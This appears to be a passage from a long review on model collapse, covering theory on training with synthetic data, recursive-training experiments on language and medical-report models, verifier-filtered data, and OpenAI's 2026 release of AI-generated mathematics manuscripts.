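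Developers may not be able to train on an ever-growing dataset, so *Collapse or Thrive* tests a regime in which data accumulates but each model trains on a fixed-size subset. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the error seemed to stabilise in this regime, but that nobody had yet proved it.

### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*. They also studied linear regression, but with a single training run on a mixture. A share p of the n examples is synthetic, and its outcomes follow slightly wrong weights. They write c² for the average squared gap between the outcomes under the wrong weights and under the right ones. If n is much larger than the number of inputs d, the error of the trained model is approximately

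σ²d/n + p²c²

The first term shrinks as the dataset size n grows, but the second does not depend on n. The regression averages over all the examples, so its weights end up a fraction p of the way from the right ones to the wrong ones, and squaring that gap gives p²c². More data from the same mixture only brings the weights closer to that point.

If σ² = 1, c² = 1 and there are 100 inputs, the second term is 0.0001 with 1% synthetic data. The first term is larger until the dataset reaches a million examples, after which extra data helps very little. With 10% synthetic data, the second term is 0.01, and the first term falls to that level at 10,000 examples.

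According to the abstract, as little as 1% synthetic data can lead to model collapse, and *Context Collapse* cites 0.1%. The formula contains no threshold, so any fixed share of synthetic data stops the error from reaching zero. But because the share is squared, the remaining error at 1% is only a ten-thousandth of c², which makes "collapse" an odd word for it.

The two regression results are compatible because they address different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues study whether the error grows without limit as generations pass, and Dohmatob and colleagues study whether it falls to zero as the dataset grows. In the accumulation column of the table, the error stays bounded but does not fall to zero.

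The pessimistic result depends on c² staying constant as the dataset grows. If the model that generates the data also improves with more data, c² can fall at the same rate as the first term, and the error keeps falling towards zero. Which case is more realistic for science probably depends on the claim. Newer models may well describe well-studied genes more accurately, but enlarging the rest of the corpus does not improve a guess based on one weak study.

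The result also depends on all the synthetic examples sharing the same mistake. If they came in equal parts from ten generators with independent mistakes, the mistakes would partly cancel and the second term would be a tenth as large. Models trained on mostly the same papers are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested two refined ways of mixing real and synthetic data. One gives synthetic examples less weight in training, and for a large dataset the best weight is close to zero. The other repeatedly trains a model on the mixture, uses it to generate better synthetic data, and mixes that with real data again. With enough real data, this makes the error fall with dataset size again, although in their simulations training on only the real data worked better. Both methods require knowing which examples are synthetic, and a corpus without provenance records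 lacks that information.

They also found that synthetic data can harm larger models more than smaller ones. Their theory predicts that once a model has more adjustable parameters than training examples, making it larger can reduce the damage but not remove it.

### The dispute over the word

Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 publications and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three concern the model's error, which may rise catastrophically, rise at all, or grow without limit. In the other five, the variety of the output shrinks towards nothing, extra data helps less than it used to, distinct groups in the data merge or disappear, rare cases vanish, or the model produces things that real data would never contain.

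Collapse has so many definitions that researchers can disagree about whether the same graph shows it. In one experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, an image model's error score doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted it as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

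Schaeffer and colleagues then argue that the most feared versions rest on unrealistic conditions. Nobody deletes the internet after training a model. Developers use more computing power, more data and better-filtered data each time, and synthetic text joins the real text instead of replacing it, even though the real share falls. Under these conditions, they expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error. They do expect models to lose rare cases and some distinct groups, without being able to say how many or how fast. (Schaeffer is also an author of the accumulation paper, so *Position* partly defends his own result.)

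They add that theorems often omit how long collapse takes. In the simplest model, each generation resamples from a fixed list of outcomes until only one is left, and the expected number of generations this takes grows with the sample size. Public text contains around a quadrillion tokens (words and word fragments), and they calculate that at that scale people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But a side effect reported in only one document has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation, whatever the size of the corpus.

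Researchers who defend the warnings have several replies. Dohmatob and colleagues get their result from a mixture of real and synthetic data, so it does not depend on deleting the real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) objects to judging by average error at all, because developers of large language models carry out one sequence of training runs, not thousands. It proposes calling a process collapsed if, even with ever larger samples, the probability that the estimate is at least some fixed distance from the truth approaches 1. In the bell curve example, an average can hide the collapse, because the expected variance can stay constant while the variance in each actual run goes to zero.

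*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data. By that standard, the accumulation column in the table clearly shows collapse. Accumulation may also fail in ways that the average error does not capture. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that image models under accumulation gradually went from generating new images to reproducing their training images, though the experiment ran for fewer than ten generations, too few to show whether this levels off.

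Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge a more practical reply, that being too cautious may do less harm than letting the internet fill up with poor synthetic data. They also acknowledge that their conditions concern the first, large-scale stage of training and may not fit other settings. A small scientific database that a laboratory fills mainly with model predictions could be one such setting.

On this evidence, Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right that a developer who keeps the real data will not end up with a useless model. That is not enough for a world model, which also has to get rare findings right, and the two sides hardly disagree about rare findings.

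### Replay: when a generator meets its own output

Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) use a game rather than probabilities or average errors in *Language Generation with Replay*. In the original game, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024, an adversary secretly picks a target language, meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known class of languages. In each round the adversary reveals a valid string, and a generator then outputs a string. The generator succeeds if, from some round onwards, all its outputs are valid and new. In the replay version, the adversary may also reveal the generator's earlier outputs, including invalid ones, without marking them.

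How much harm this does depends on what one demands of the generator:

- If some fixed number of distinct examples is enough for every language in the class, replay makes no difference, and the same number is still enough.
- If the required number may depend on the language, replay does no harm when the class is finite. But it makes the task impossible for some infinite classes whose languages can be numbered one by one, all of which a generator could handle before.
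- If the generator only has to succeed eventually, with no advance limit on how long it takes, replay is harmless for every class that can be numbered in this way, but not for some larger ones.

An obvious defence is to ignore any example that matches an earlier output. Racca and colleagues make this work in the fixed-number case by restricting what the generator may output at the start. In general it is risky, because the adversary can hold back a valid string until the generator has produced it, and the filter then discards a genuine example. Similarly, if a laboratory confirmed a model's guess about a gene, a developer who removed every document that agreed with the model's earlier output would discard the confirmation.

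Replay does the most damage when the generator has to publish a whole model of the language that anyone can sample from. Even a finite class of languages can then become impossible to generate. Suppose there are three large groups of statements, A, B and C, and everyone knows that exactly two of them are true. The first published model covers A and B. Other people publish statements sampled from it, and in time the corpus contains every statement from all three groups. C must be true, because its statements cannot have come from the model. But the corpus would be the same whether A was true and B was model output, or the other way round. More text of this kind will never show which is true, but a record of which statements came from the model would.

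These impossibility results are for the worst case. They assume that an adversary chooses the order of the examples and that the generator has unlimited computing power, and they ignore how often a statement appears. Real corpora are not arranged to mislead anyone, and frequencies may contain useful clues, so the results show what no method can guarantee but not what usually happens.

### Contamination as an epidemic

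Most of this mathematics follows one chain of models, but Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, considers many models that share many corpora, using the equations epidemiologists use for diseases that pass between two populations. A corpus counts as infected if it contains enough synthetic text to measurably degrade models trained on it. Infected corpora infect models during training, and infected models infect further corpora when people publish the models' output. Corpora recover when somebody filters them, and models recover when developers retrain them on clean data. In the version Wang recommends, both can be reinfected.

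The central quantity is the basic reproduction number:

R₀ = √( β_D β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M)) )

The subscripts D and M stand for data and models. β is the rate of infection, γ the rate of recovery, and μ the rate at which old corpora or models go out of use. R₀ contains a square root because contamination has to pass from data to a model and back to complete one cycle. A small contamination dies out if R₀ is below 1, while contamination settles at a lasting level if R₀ is above 1.

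Wang's baseline uses monthly rates of β_D = 0.216, β_M = 0.340, γ_D = 0.099, γ_M = 0.060, μ_D = 0.02 and μ_M = 0.03, which give R₀ = 2.62. R₀ is 1.10 in an optimistic scenario and 6.63 in a pessimistic one. In a sensitivity analysis, γ_D, the rate at which people detect and remove contaminated data, had the largest influence on R₀. Even so, filtering alone would bring the baseline R₀ below 1 only if γ_D rose from 0.099 to about 0.80.

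The threshold is standard epidemic theory, but the inputs are weak. Wang calculated the filtering rate by multiplying a detection rate of about 85% by a guess that 12% of platforms use detectors, and calls the scenarios illustrative. The model also assumes that every corpus is about equally exposed to every model, but a curated protein database and a general web crawl differ in their exposure. Wang reports that the equations fit simulations less well when the connections are uneven. The number 2.62 is therefore not useful, but the model's structure is, because it shows how cleaning corpora protects models and vice versa.

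### What happens to a false claim

Most of these theorems concern how well a model fits a distribution or how much variety it keeps. The replay results concern whether output is valid, but not how confident a model is in it. Wang's equations count contaminated corpora, but true statements in AI-written prose can also contaminate a corpus. A model can therefore do well by the usual measures while becoming more confident in a particular false claim.

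In the regression example with 10 inputs and 111 examples, suppose one input is a gene that has no effect on the outcome. By chance, the first dataset will suggest a small effect, and under accumulation every synthetic batch repeats it with some added noise. After 100 generations there are 11,100 rows. Software that treats them as independent measurements reports a standard error (the expected size of the chance error in the gene's estimated effect) one tenth as large as at the start, when the true size of that error has grown by a factor of 1.28, the square root of 1.635. As a result, a conventional significance test wrongly detects an effect about 88% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

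Some recent theory comes closer to this problem. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) examines whether generated labels make a variable-selection procedure, run before the final model is fitted, discard variables that matter. That would be the opposite mistake, the loss of a true claim. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which studies errors in information an AI agent writes and stores for itself, argues that collapse results track an average across generations, and that this average can describe an outcome that rarely occurs. In one of its settings, all but 3.6% of 220 runs ended at one of two extremes.

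In the regression example, a developer who checked the model's predictions against real outcomes would see the error level off at 0.163σ², consistent with the theorem. The developer would not learn from this check that the model now assigned near certainty to an effect that does not exist.

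## Controlled experiments on repeated training

Experiments with real neural networks mostly measure the quantities that the theorems describe, so they would also fail to detect false certainty about a single claim. In some recent experiments, researchers also test the model on factual questions after each generation of training, which is closer to measuring what matters for a world model.

### The first language-model experiments

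The usual measure is perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about each next token in a text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) started with OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters that Meta had already trained on general text. They trained it further on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34 on other articles in the set. They then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block, and trained the next model on the continuations. They repeated the chain five times. Each chain ran for ten generations, according to a later reanalysis, *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning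 Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026).

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" reports that perplexity got worse by 20 to 28 points when none of the original text was kept in the training data. When a random 10% of the original text stayed in each generation's training data, perplexity got only slightly worse. Perplexity does not measure whether the generated text is factually accurate. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt concerned the builders of medieval church towers, and the first-generation model's continuation mentioned a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires.

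Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested accumulation on neural networks as well as in theory. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories, and then repeated the training, either replacing the old data with model output or adding the output to it. With replacement, error on held-out stories rose every generation, and by the eighth a model was writing about "Grandma's possibilitant". With accumulation, error stayed level or fell. When they replaced the old data with increasingly large synthetic sets, the models still got worse, but more slowly, so the benefit of accumulation did not come from the amount of data alone.

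They got much the same result over eight generations with a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules. With images of faces, accumulation slowed the decline without stopping it, and details such as glasses disappeared. The stories they print go up to generation 10 under replacement but only to generation 5 under accumulation. TinyStories is also an odd stand-in for human text, because it was generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

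Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, repeated the OPT-125m experiment but had the model write without a prompt. Shumailov and colleagues had prompted every generation with real Wikipedia text, so human writing always guided the output. After ten generations without fresh human text, perplexity had risen from 47 to 102, and the training data contained only 59% of its original rare words. With 10%, 30% and 50% fresh text, perplexity levelled off at 68, 56 and 52, and the share of rare words at 69%, 81% and 89%. Even 10% fresh text therefore stopped the decline, but at a level well below the starting point.

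### Generated text in pretraining

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models to find out how much generated text developers can mix into pretraining data, the large corpus used to train a model from scratch. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens of text. The natural text came from an unfiltered crawl of the web. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the synthetic text, either by rewriting web pages or by writing textbook chapters on topics from the crawl. Synthetic text made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the training data, and the researchers measured each model's error in predicting held-out text from a range of sources.

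A mixture of one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text worked best. At larger data budgets, models trained on this mixture reached a given error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten pages alone gave no such gain. Textbook chapters alone and a mixture with two thirds textbooks both did notably worse than web text. A mixture with one third textbooks beat web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, though the advantage seemed to shrink as models got larger.

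This is good evidence that generated text can be useful, and it comes from much larger models than the earlier experiments. But it covers only one round of training, since no model in the study was trained on the output of another model in the study. Part of the gain may come from cleaning the web crawl.

The result also does not show that the models weigh evidence correctly. After training on a rewritten page, a model could predict held-out text better and still treat the original and the rewrite as separate evidence for the same claim.

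In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues tested repeated rounds of continual pretraining, in which a developer keeps training an existing model on new text. They report that accuracy consistently dropped when a large share of the text was synthetic. Curating the synthetic text in realistic ways only partly reduced the drop.

### Radiology reports and clinical notes

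He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested repeated training on medical records. Their largest experiment used 216,307 chest X-ray reports that radiologists at a Boston hospital wrote between 2011 and 2016. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, on the real reports to produce generation 0, which then wrote an equal number of synthetic reports. They trained generation 1 only on those synthetic reports and continued this way to generation 4. Each generation started from the original GPT-2 weights, so any deterioration had to come through the data.

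The vocabulary of the reports shrank from 12,078 distinct words to about 200. By generation 4, 95% of the reports followed a narrow template. In the sample the researchers checked, no report mentioned a mass, a nodule or a fracture. Most of the remaining findings were pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart.

This resembles the loss of rare cases that sampling theory predicts, but chance alone is unlikely to cause it so fast. A finding in 1% of the reports would appear in more than 2,000 of them, and random sampling would almost never remove it in four rounds. The generation settings are a likelier cause. He and colleagues had GPT-2 choose only among the 50 most probable tokens at each step and used a temperature of 0.7, which gives likely tokens more weight than the model's own probabilities do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also saw faster deterioration at a low temperature.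 Chatbots probably choose text in a similar way when asked for a report, so these settings are realistic, but the results depend on them.

The researchers ran the same test on 790 clinical notes from several specialties. The number of distinct medical terms fell from 656 to 222 over four generations, with almost half the loss in the first generation.

They then repeated the procedure with Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 records of glaucoma patients from a hospital in Beijing. This time the vocabulary grew from 11,195 distinct words to 37,456, which would have looked like an improvement to a developer who monitored only vocabulary, but the new words were mostly irrelevant. Terms for glaucoma subtypes became 78.5% less frequent, and terms for drugs and procedures became 69.1% less frequent.

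The larger model's contribution to this difference is unclear because the type of document, the number of records and the generation settings also changed. One new setting penalised repeated words, which could by itself push a model towards unrelated vocabulary.

#### Confidence and missed diagnoses

He and colleagues describe the models as falsely confident, but their evidence is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. They did not have any model rate its confidence in a diagnosis. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 radiology reports per generation, the fourth-generation GPT-2 had a perplexity of 211.5 on real reports and 1.08 on its own output, which corresponds to a probability of about 93% for each next token. The model could predict its own stock phrases almost perfectly but could no longer predict what radiologists write. This is a serious failure, but it does not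 show how much probability the model would assign to a diagnosis.

An experiment with medical images comes closer to showing how repeated training might affect patients. Each generation of R2GenGPT, a system that writes reports from chest X-rays, trained on the same 9,781 real X-rays paired with the previous generation's reports. The average detection rate for five serious findings fell from 80% to 8%. The rate of reports that declared no acute findings when a serious condition was present rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

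The real X-rays gave little protection because an earlier model had written the text that the system learned to produce for each image. R2GenGPT also searched for the most probable report instead of drawing one at random. As in the drug example, training on best guesses narrows the spread of answers and also shifts their average.

The exact percentages may be unreliable. He and colleagues report that detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) fell from 82% to 30%. They also report that generation 4 identified it in 95.2% of all images while classifying 95.2% as normal. Counting the phrase "no pneumothorax" as a positive finding could produce such numbers.

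Two physicians also edited 100 generated discharge summaries without knowing which generation had written them. The model was already poor before the loop began, since they changed 56.8% of the text it wrote after training on real summaries. In the last two generations, they changed an average of 87.6%.

#### Which remedies worked

He and colleagues tried to slow the deterioration in the experiment with 5,000 reports per generation. They mixed in freshly drawn real reports, increased the number of synthetic ones, or filtered the mixture. Their filter used a larger version of GPT-2 to compare reports. It kept the three quarters of synthetic reports that were closest to real ones, and the half of the real reports that were least typical, so as to preserve unusual cases. These were the results at generation 4:

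| Training data | Perplexity on real reports | Distinct words in generated reports |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only, 5,000 reports each time | 211.5 | 62 |
| Synthetic only, rising to 25,000 reports | 346.6 | 84 |
| 25% real, unfiltered | 8.19 | 43 |
| 25% real, filtered | 8.09 | 93 |

Perplexity fell to 6.81 with 50% real reports and to 6.21 with 75%, not far above the roughly 5.4 of the model trained only on real reports. Keeping real data clearly helped a model predict real reports.

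In experiments by He and colleagues, the model's output had fewer distinct words with 25% real reports and no filter than with no real reports. Adding the filter more than doubled the number of distinct words, but only to 93. The paper gives the starting vocabulary as 6,025 words in one place and 3,611 in another. Its abstract says that mixing with filtering "effectively preserves diversity", which is hard to reconcile with either drop.

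They also conclude that more synthetic data makes matters worse. The evidence is weak, because the value of 211.5 has a reported spread of 209.

Filtering for typical text can do harm by removing rare words. When Le kept only the half of OPT-125m's samples with the highest probability under the model, the share of rare words in the training data fell to 5%, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. The filter used by He and colleagues also favours synthetic text that resembles the rest, but it may have avoided the same result because it selects atypical real reports. They did not test the two parts separately.

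Adding 4,000 synthetic chest X-rays to 1,000 real ones did not consistently improve programs that learned to diagnose from the images. The share of synthetic X-rays that looked male rose from 53% to 70% over four generations of an image generator.

### Scientific abstracts

Le also trained OPT-125m on 20,700 abstracts of computational linguistics papers from 2023 to 2026, all newer than the model's original training data. In each of ten generations, 30% of the training text was human-written and the previous model generated the rest. Le trained a control model only on human-written abstracts from the same period.

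When each generation restarted from the original OPT-125m weights, the later models gave rare words in new abstracts about 38% less probability than the control did, and common words about 19% less. When each generation continued from the previous one's weights, the gap for rare words grew to about 56% and was still widening. Rare words in an abstract are often the names of methods, datasets or languages, so a model that handles them badly has probably lost some of the technical content. The measure does not show which claims the model would now get wrong.

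### Factual accuracy and fluency

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested factual accuracy and fluency separately in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, Google's 1-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia text for about fifteen generations, with 25%, 50% or 100% of the text generated by the previous model. After each generation, they asked the model 500 multiple-choice questions about history, geography, religion and world facts. They also recorded the probability it gave to the words of its answer.

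When trained only on synthetic text, the model soon gave wrong answers in the right format and then produced gibberish. With 25% or 50% synthetic text, its answers stayed well formed but became less accurate. One question, based on a passage about Hernando Cortés, asked why the Spanish had come to America. The original model gave the correct answer, expanding Spanish territory, a probability of 0.999. By generation 6, the model trained with 25% synthetic text gave a wrong answer, "escaping oppression at home", a probability of 0.936, which rose to 0.982 by generation 10.

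A developer who monitored only the form of the answers would have missed this error. The training text was general Wikipedia material, not a false document about the Spanish, and the model seems to have drifted in a way that happened to change this answer. The first round of training also corrected an answer that the original model had gotten wrong, on a question about Indian religion.

Some of the numbers are also unreliable. An appendix gives a mean accuracy of 0.72 for one question format, but the plotted accuracy for that format never exceeds around half that. In another part of the study, training on text about religion slowed the loss of accuracy on religion questions roughly fifteenfold. But the researchers had chosen that text by its similarity to the test questions, an advantage a developer would not normally have.

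Le had better control over the facts because his training text described 2,000 fictional people, each living in one of 50 cities. Between model generations, each person moved to another city with a fixed probability. Le trained OPT-125m on a mixture of correct new text and the previous model's output, then asked it where each person lived. He counted an answer as outdated if it named a city where the person had lived earlier but no longer did.

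With 30% new text, averaged over generations 6 to 10, the results were as follows. Outdated answers are in brackets.

| People who move per generation | Restart from original weights | Continue from previous weights | New text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% correct (0%) | 65% correct (0%) | 55% correct |
| 10% | 18% correct (3%) | 50% correct (8%) | 53% correct |
| 40% | 12% correct (8%) | 28% correct (21%) | 53% correct |

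Models that continued from earlier weights did best when nobody moved, because each generation added to what the previous one had learned. But they gave many outdated answers when people moved often, because old addresses remained in both the weights and the generated text.

A wrong answer can also match a former city by luck. If 40% of people move each generation, by then a person has moved away from about three of the 50 cities. Random errors alone would therefore give the restarted models about 5% outdated answers, so their 8% is only slightly above chance. The 21% for the models that kept their weights is far above chance.

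The closest parallel in science is a finding that later work has overturned. A model trained partly on its predecessor's output can keep repeating that finding after people have stopped publishing it.

### Planting a single false claim

None of these experiments planted one false scientific claim in a model's output, let it re-enter a training corpus and measured the probability a later model assigned to it. Keisha and colleagues measured the probability of wrong answers but could not trace them to a document. Le could trace outdated answers to earlier training text, but that text was true when written, and he counted only the model's top answer without reporting its probability.

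Le's set-up would need only a few changes to test whether a model double-counts repeated claims. A researcher could assign one person a city where they have never lived, put the claim in a single generated document and have other documents repeat it. If the probability the model gives that city rose with the number of repetitions, the model would be double-counting.

That test would need a comparison, because a model that ignored all repetition would pass it but fail to learn from replication. The documents in one corpus could state that their authors copied the claim from each other, while those in another could state that each author had checked the address separately. A good world model should become much more confident in the claim after training on the second corpus, but hardly more confident after training on the first.

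### How closely the experiments resemble publishing

Most of these experiments probably exaggerate how quickly the scientific literature could damage a model. The models that train on their own output for several generations have 9 million to 8 billion parameters, and many train on only a few thousand short texts. A large model trained on a broad corpus has many other sources for common medical facts. But size may not protect a model completely, since Dohmatob and colleagues found that synthetic data can harm larger models more.

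In the repeated-training experiments, each chain contains only one kind of model, so that model's particular mistakes recur in every generation. Real corpora mix the output of many models, which should dilute the mistakes the models do not share.

These training loops have no step for deciding what is worth publishing. Physicians in the study by He and colleagues corrected the summaries, but their corrections did not go into the next round of training. He and colleagues conclude that human review fails in practice because fluent text can get past a hurried reader, but they did not test hurried readers. Their physicians rewrote most of the late-generation text, which suggests that careful readers do notice problems.

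Human selection would remove most of the failures that these experiments measure. An editor will reject gibberish, and a radiologist will notice if every report is the same. They are much less likely to catch a plausible but false sentence linking a gene to a disease, so publishing may remove the obvious failures and leave the false claims that are hardest to detect.

One generation in the Gemma experiment took about an hour of computing, whereas a claim may take years to pass from a chatbot through the literature into a new model. In that time, laboratories publish new measurements, which experiments without fresh data leave out. The delay also gives researchers more time to cite an untested claim before the next model trains on it.

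## Experiments and cases where generated data was checked first

A model's guess adds no evidence beyond the data the model already had, but a test that can reject the guess may add new information. Suppose a laboratory tests every guess a model makes about which genes affect a disease, and the developer adds only the ones that pass to the training corpus. These guesses are more likely to be true than untested ones, because false guesses pass the test less often than true ones.

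Two probabilities describe a verifier: φ, the probability that it accepts a correct item, and ψ, the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The likelihood ratio of acceptance is φ/ψ. If a share p of the generated items is wrong, the accepted items contain correct and wrong ones in the proportion

(1 − p)φ : pψ

The correct ones are therefore in the majority as long as p is below

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

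In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) call p* the breakdown point. It is 0.5 when nothing is checked, because φ and ψ are then equal, and 1 when the verifier never accepts an error.

The laboratory test in the gene example gives a positive result for 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so p* is 0.75. If 90% of the model's guesses are wrong, one test is too weak, because only 25% of the guesses it accepts are true. Requiring two independent positive results raises that share to 50%, and requiring three raises it to 75%.

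Feng and colleagues prove a stronger result for yes-or-no classification with unlimited generated data. A model trained on the accepted items becomes perfectly accurate if p is below p*, and learns the opposite of the truth if p is above it. This result is too optimistic for scientific claims. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that it treats errors as random label noise. A model that is wrong about one gene will probably repeat the mistake in every document it writes about that gene, and correct statements about other genes cannot correct it.

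### Experiments with good and bad verifiers

Feng and colleagues trained a small model on 200,000 examples to calculate a matrix's eigenvalues, a set of numbers that summarise what the matrix does. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of new matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of the matrices. But the model often failed to pick out a good candidate. When it chose the one to which it gave the highest probability, its answer was that accurate for only 19.2% of the matrices.

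A new model trained from scratch on ten million unchecked generated answers, 50 times the size of the generator's own training set, still performed worse than the generator. When a perfect checker kept only answers within 1% of the correct answer, accuracy nearly doubled.

Feng and colleagues found that weaker checkers, which kept every good answer and a fraction of the bad ones, also helped. The new model overtook the generator at a p* of about 0.65, where the checker let through just over half of the bad answers. They call this threshold close to the generator's error rate, as their theorem predicts, but that rate was about 80%, so the agreement is rough.

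In a second experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on an eighth of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries. The model then summarised all the articles. They kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones, and a model trained on these did better than one trained on all the professional summaries.

This is strong evidence that selection can make generated text valuable. But the verifier compared every generated summary with a human one, so the selection still used information from the human summaries. A developer without those summaries could not have made the same selection.

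#### Repeated rounds

Yi and colleagues studied what happens when a developer generates, checks and retrains many times. In their theory, the model estimates the weights θ of a linear regression, and the verifier has its own idea of the right weights, θ_c. It accepts a generated example with inputs x and outcome y if

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

The left side is the gap between the outcome and the verifier's prediction. On the right, r sets how strict the verifier is, ‖x‖ is the size of the inputs, and σ_c allows for random noise.

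In the first round, the check removes some of the model's random error and can bring its weights closer to the truth. Over many rounds, if the synthetic batches keep growing, the expected distance between the model's weights and θ_c, the verifier's estimate of the true weights, shrinks towards zero. A stricter verifier only speeds this up. If θ_c is slightly wrong, the model may therefore improve at first, then level off or get worse as it takes on the verifier's error.

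In their image experiment, a model trained on only 500 real images of handwritten digits generated new ones for 40 rounds. In each round, it retrained on the 10% that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the model improved to an error score of 21.17, not far from the 17.56 of a model trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, the improvement stopped early or even reversed.

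*Spend Wisely* (2025) reports a similar reversal in mathematical reasoning, where a reward model (a model trained to score answers) filtered the generated data. When the amount of generated data stayed constant across rounds, performance rose and then fell. Increasing the amount each round generally gave better results, though some runs still declined after very extensive training.

For a world model, the long-run result matters more than the early gains. A training loop controlled by experiments should move the world model's probabilities closer to the truth, while one controlled by another model will tend to reproduce that other model's probabilities.

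### Formal proofs

Proof checkers are less likely than any other check to accept an error. In Lean, the best-known proof checker, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a programming language, and the computer checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved. A proof that passes is valid regardless of who wrote it or how many earlier attempts failed. Later models can train on it without learning a false theorem, provided the formal statement matches what its author meant.

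An error in translating a problem into Lean can make a theorem apply only to numbers that are both less than 2 and greater than 3. No such numbers exist, so any statement about them is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, though this is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

Checking can be fast even for difficult mathematics. OpenAI said an unreleased model took about 88 hours to develop its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Formalising and verifying the solution took another 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* (2026).

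#### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026) reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation.

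People have to read the other proofs. OpenAI warned that some of them might contain errors, and it had already written in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such arguments is hard to establish without expert review.

One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two had taken from it, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. OpenAI said an internal audit found the sign error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* (2026), but a later report, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), credits outside experts.

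The three withdrawn manuscripts are a real example of source dependence, since one mistake spoiled all of them. A developer who copied the repository on the first day would have three documents that seem to support one another. The manuscripts now carry a note explaining the gap, but OpenAI keeps earlier versions public, so a careless crawl could still collect the faulty proofs without the note.

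Within a day, 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, had been withdrawn or revised. That share is a poor estimate of the error rate because outside mathematicians had read so few of the manuscripts closely. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his field, number theory, and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Bad writing slows the checking. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the texts as AI slop, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other authors better.

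Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. These failures don't affect how much readers can trust a theorem with a correct Lean proof, but they matter a great deal for the other results. Suppose the model solved 300 of the 4,000 problems, and readers without a proof checker wrongly accepted 2% of the 3,700 failures. That would add 74 wrong results to the 300 right ones, so about one published result in five would be false.

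An earlier release was smaller and more thoroughly checked. In August, OpenAI published ten results from its model Astra, all with Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry", the placeholder Lean programmers use for an unproved step. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026), the same model found and formalised the arguments. Lean would still reject an invalid proof, but a model that misunderstood a problem while solving it might repeat the mistake when writing the formal statement.

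### Research that no program can check

Checking most empirical claims requires an experiment, which may take months and can give the wrong answer. Even in machine learning, where experiments run on computers, an expert needs a long time to judge whether the results support a general conclusion.

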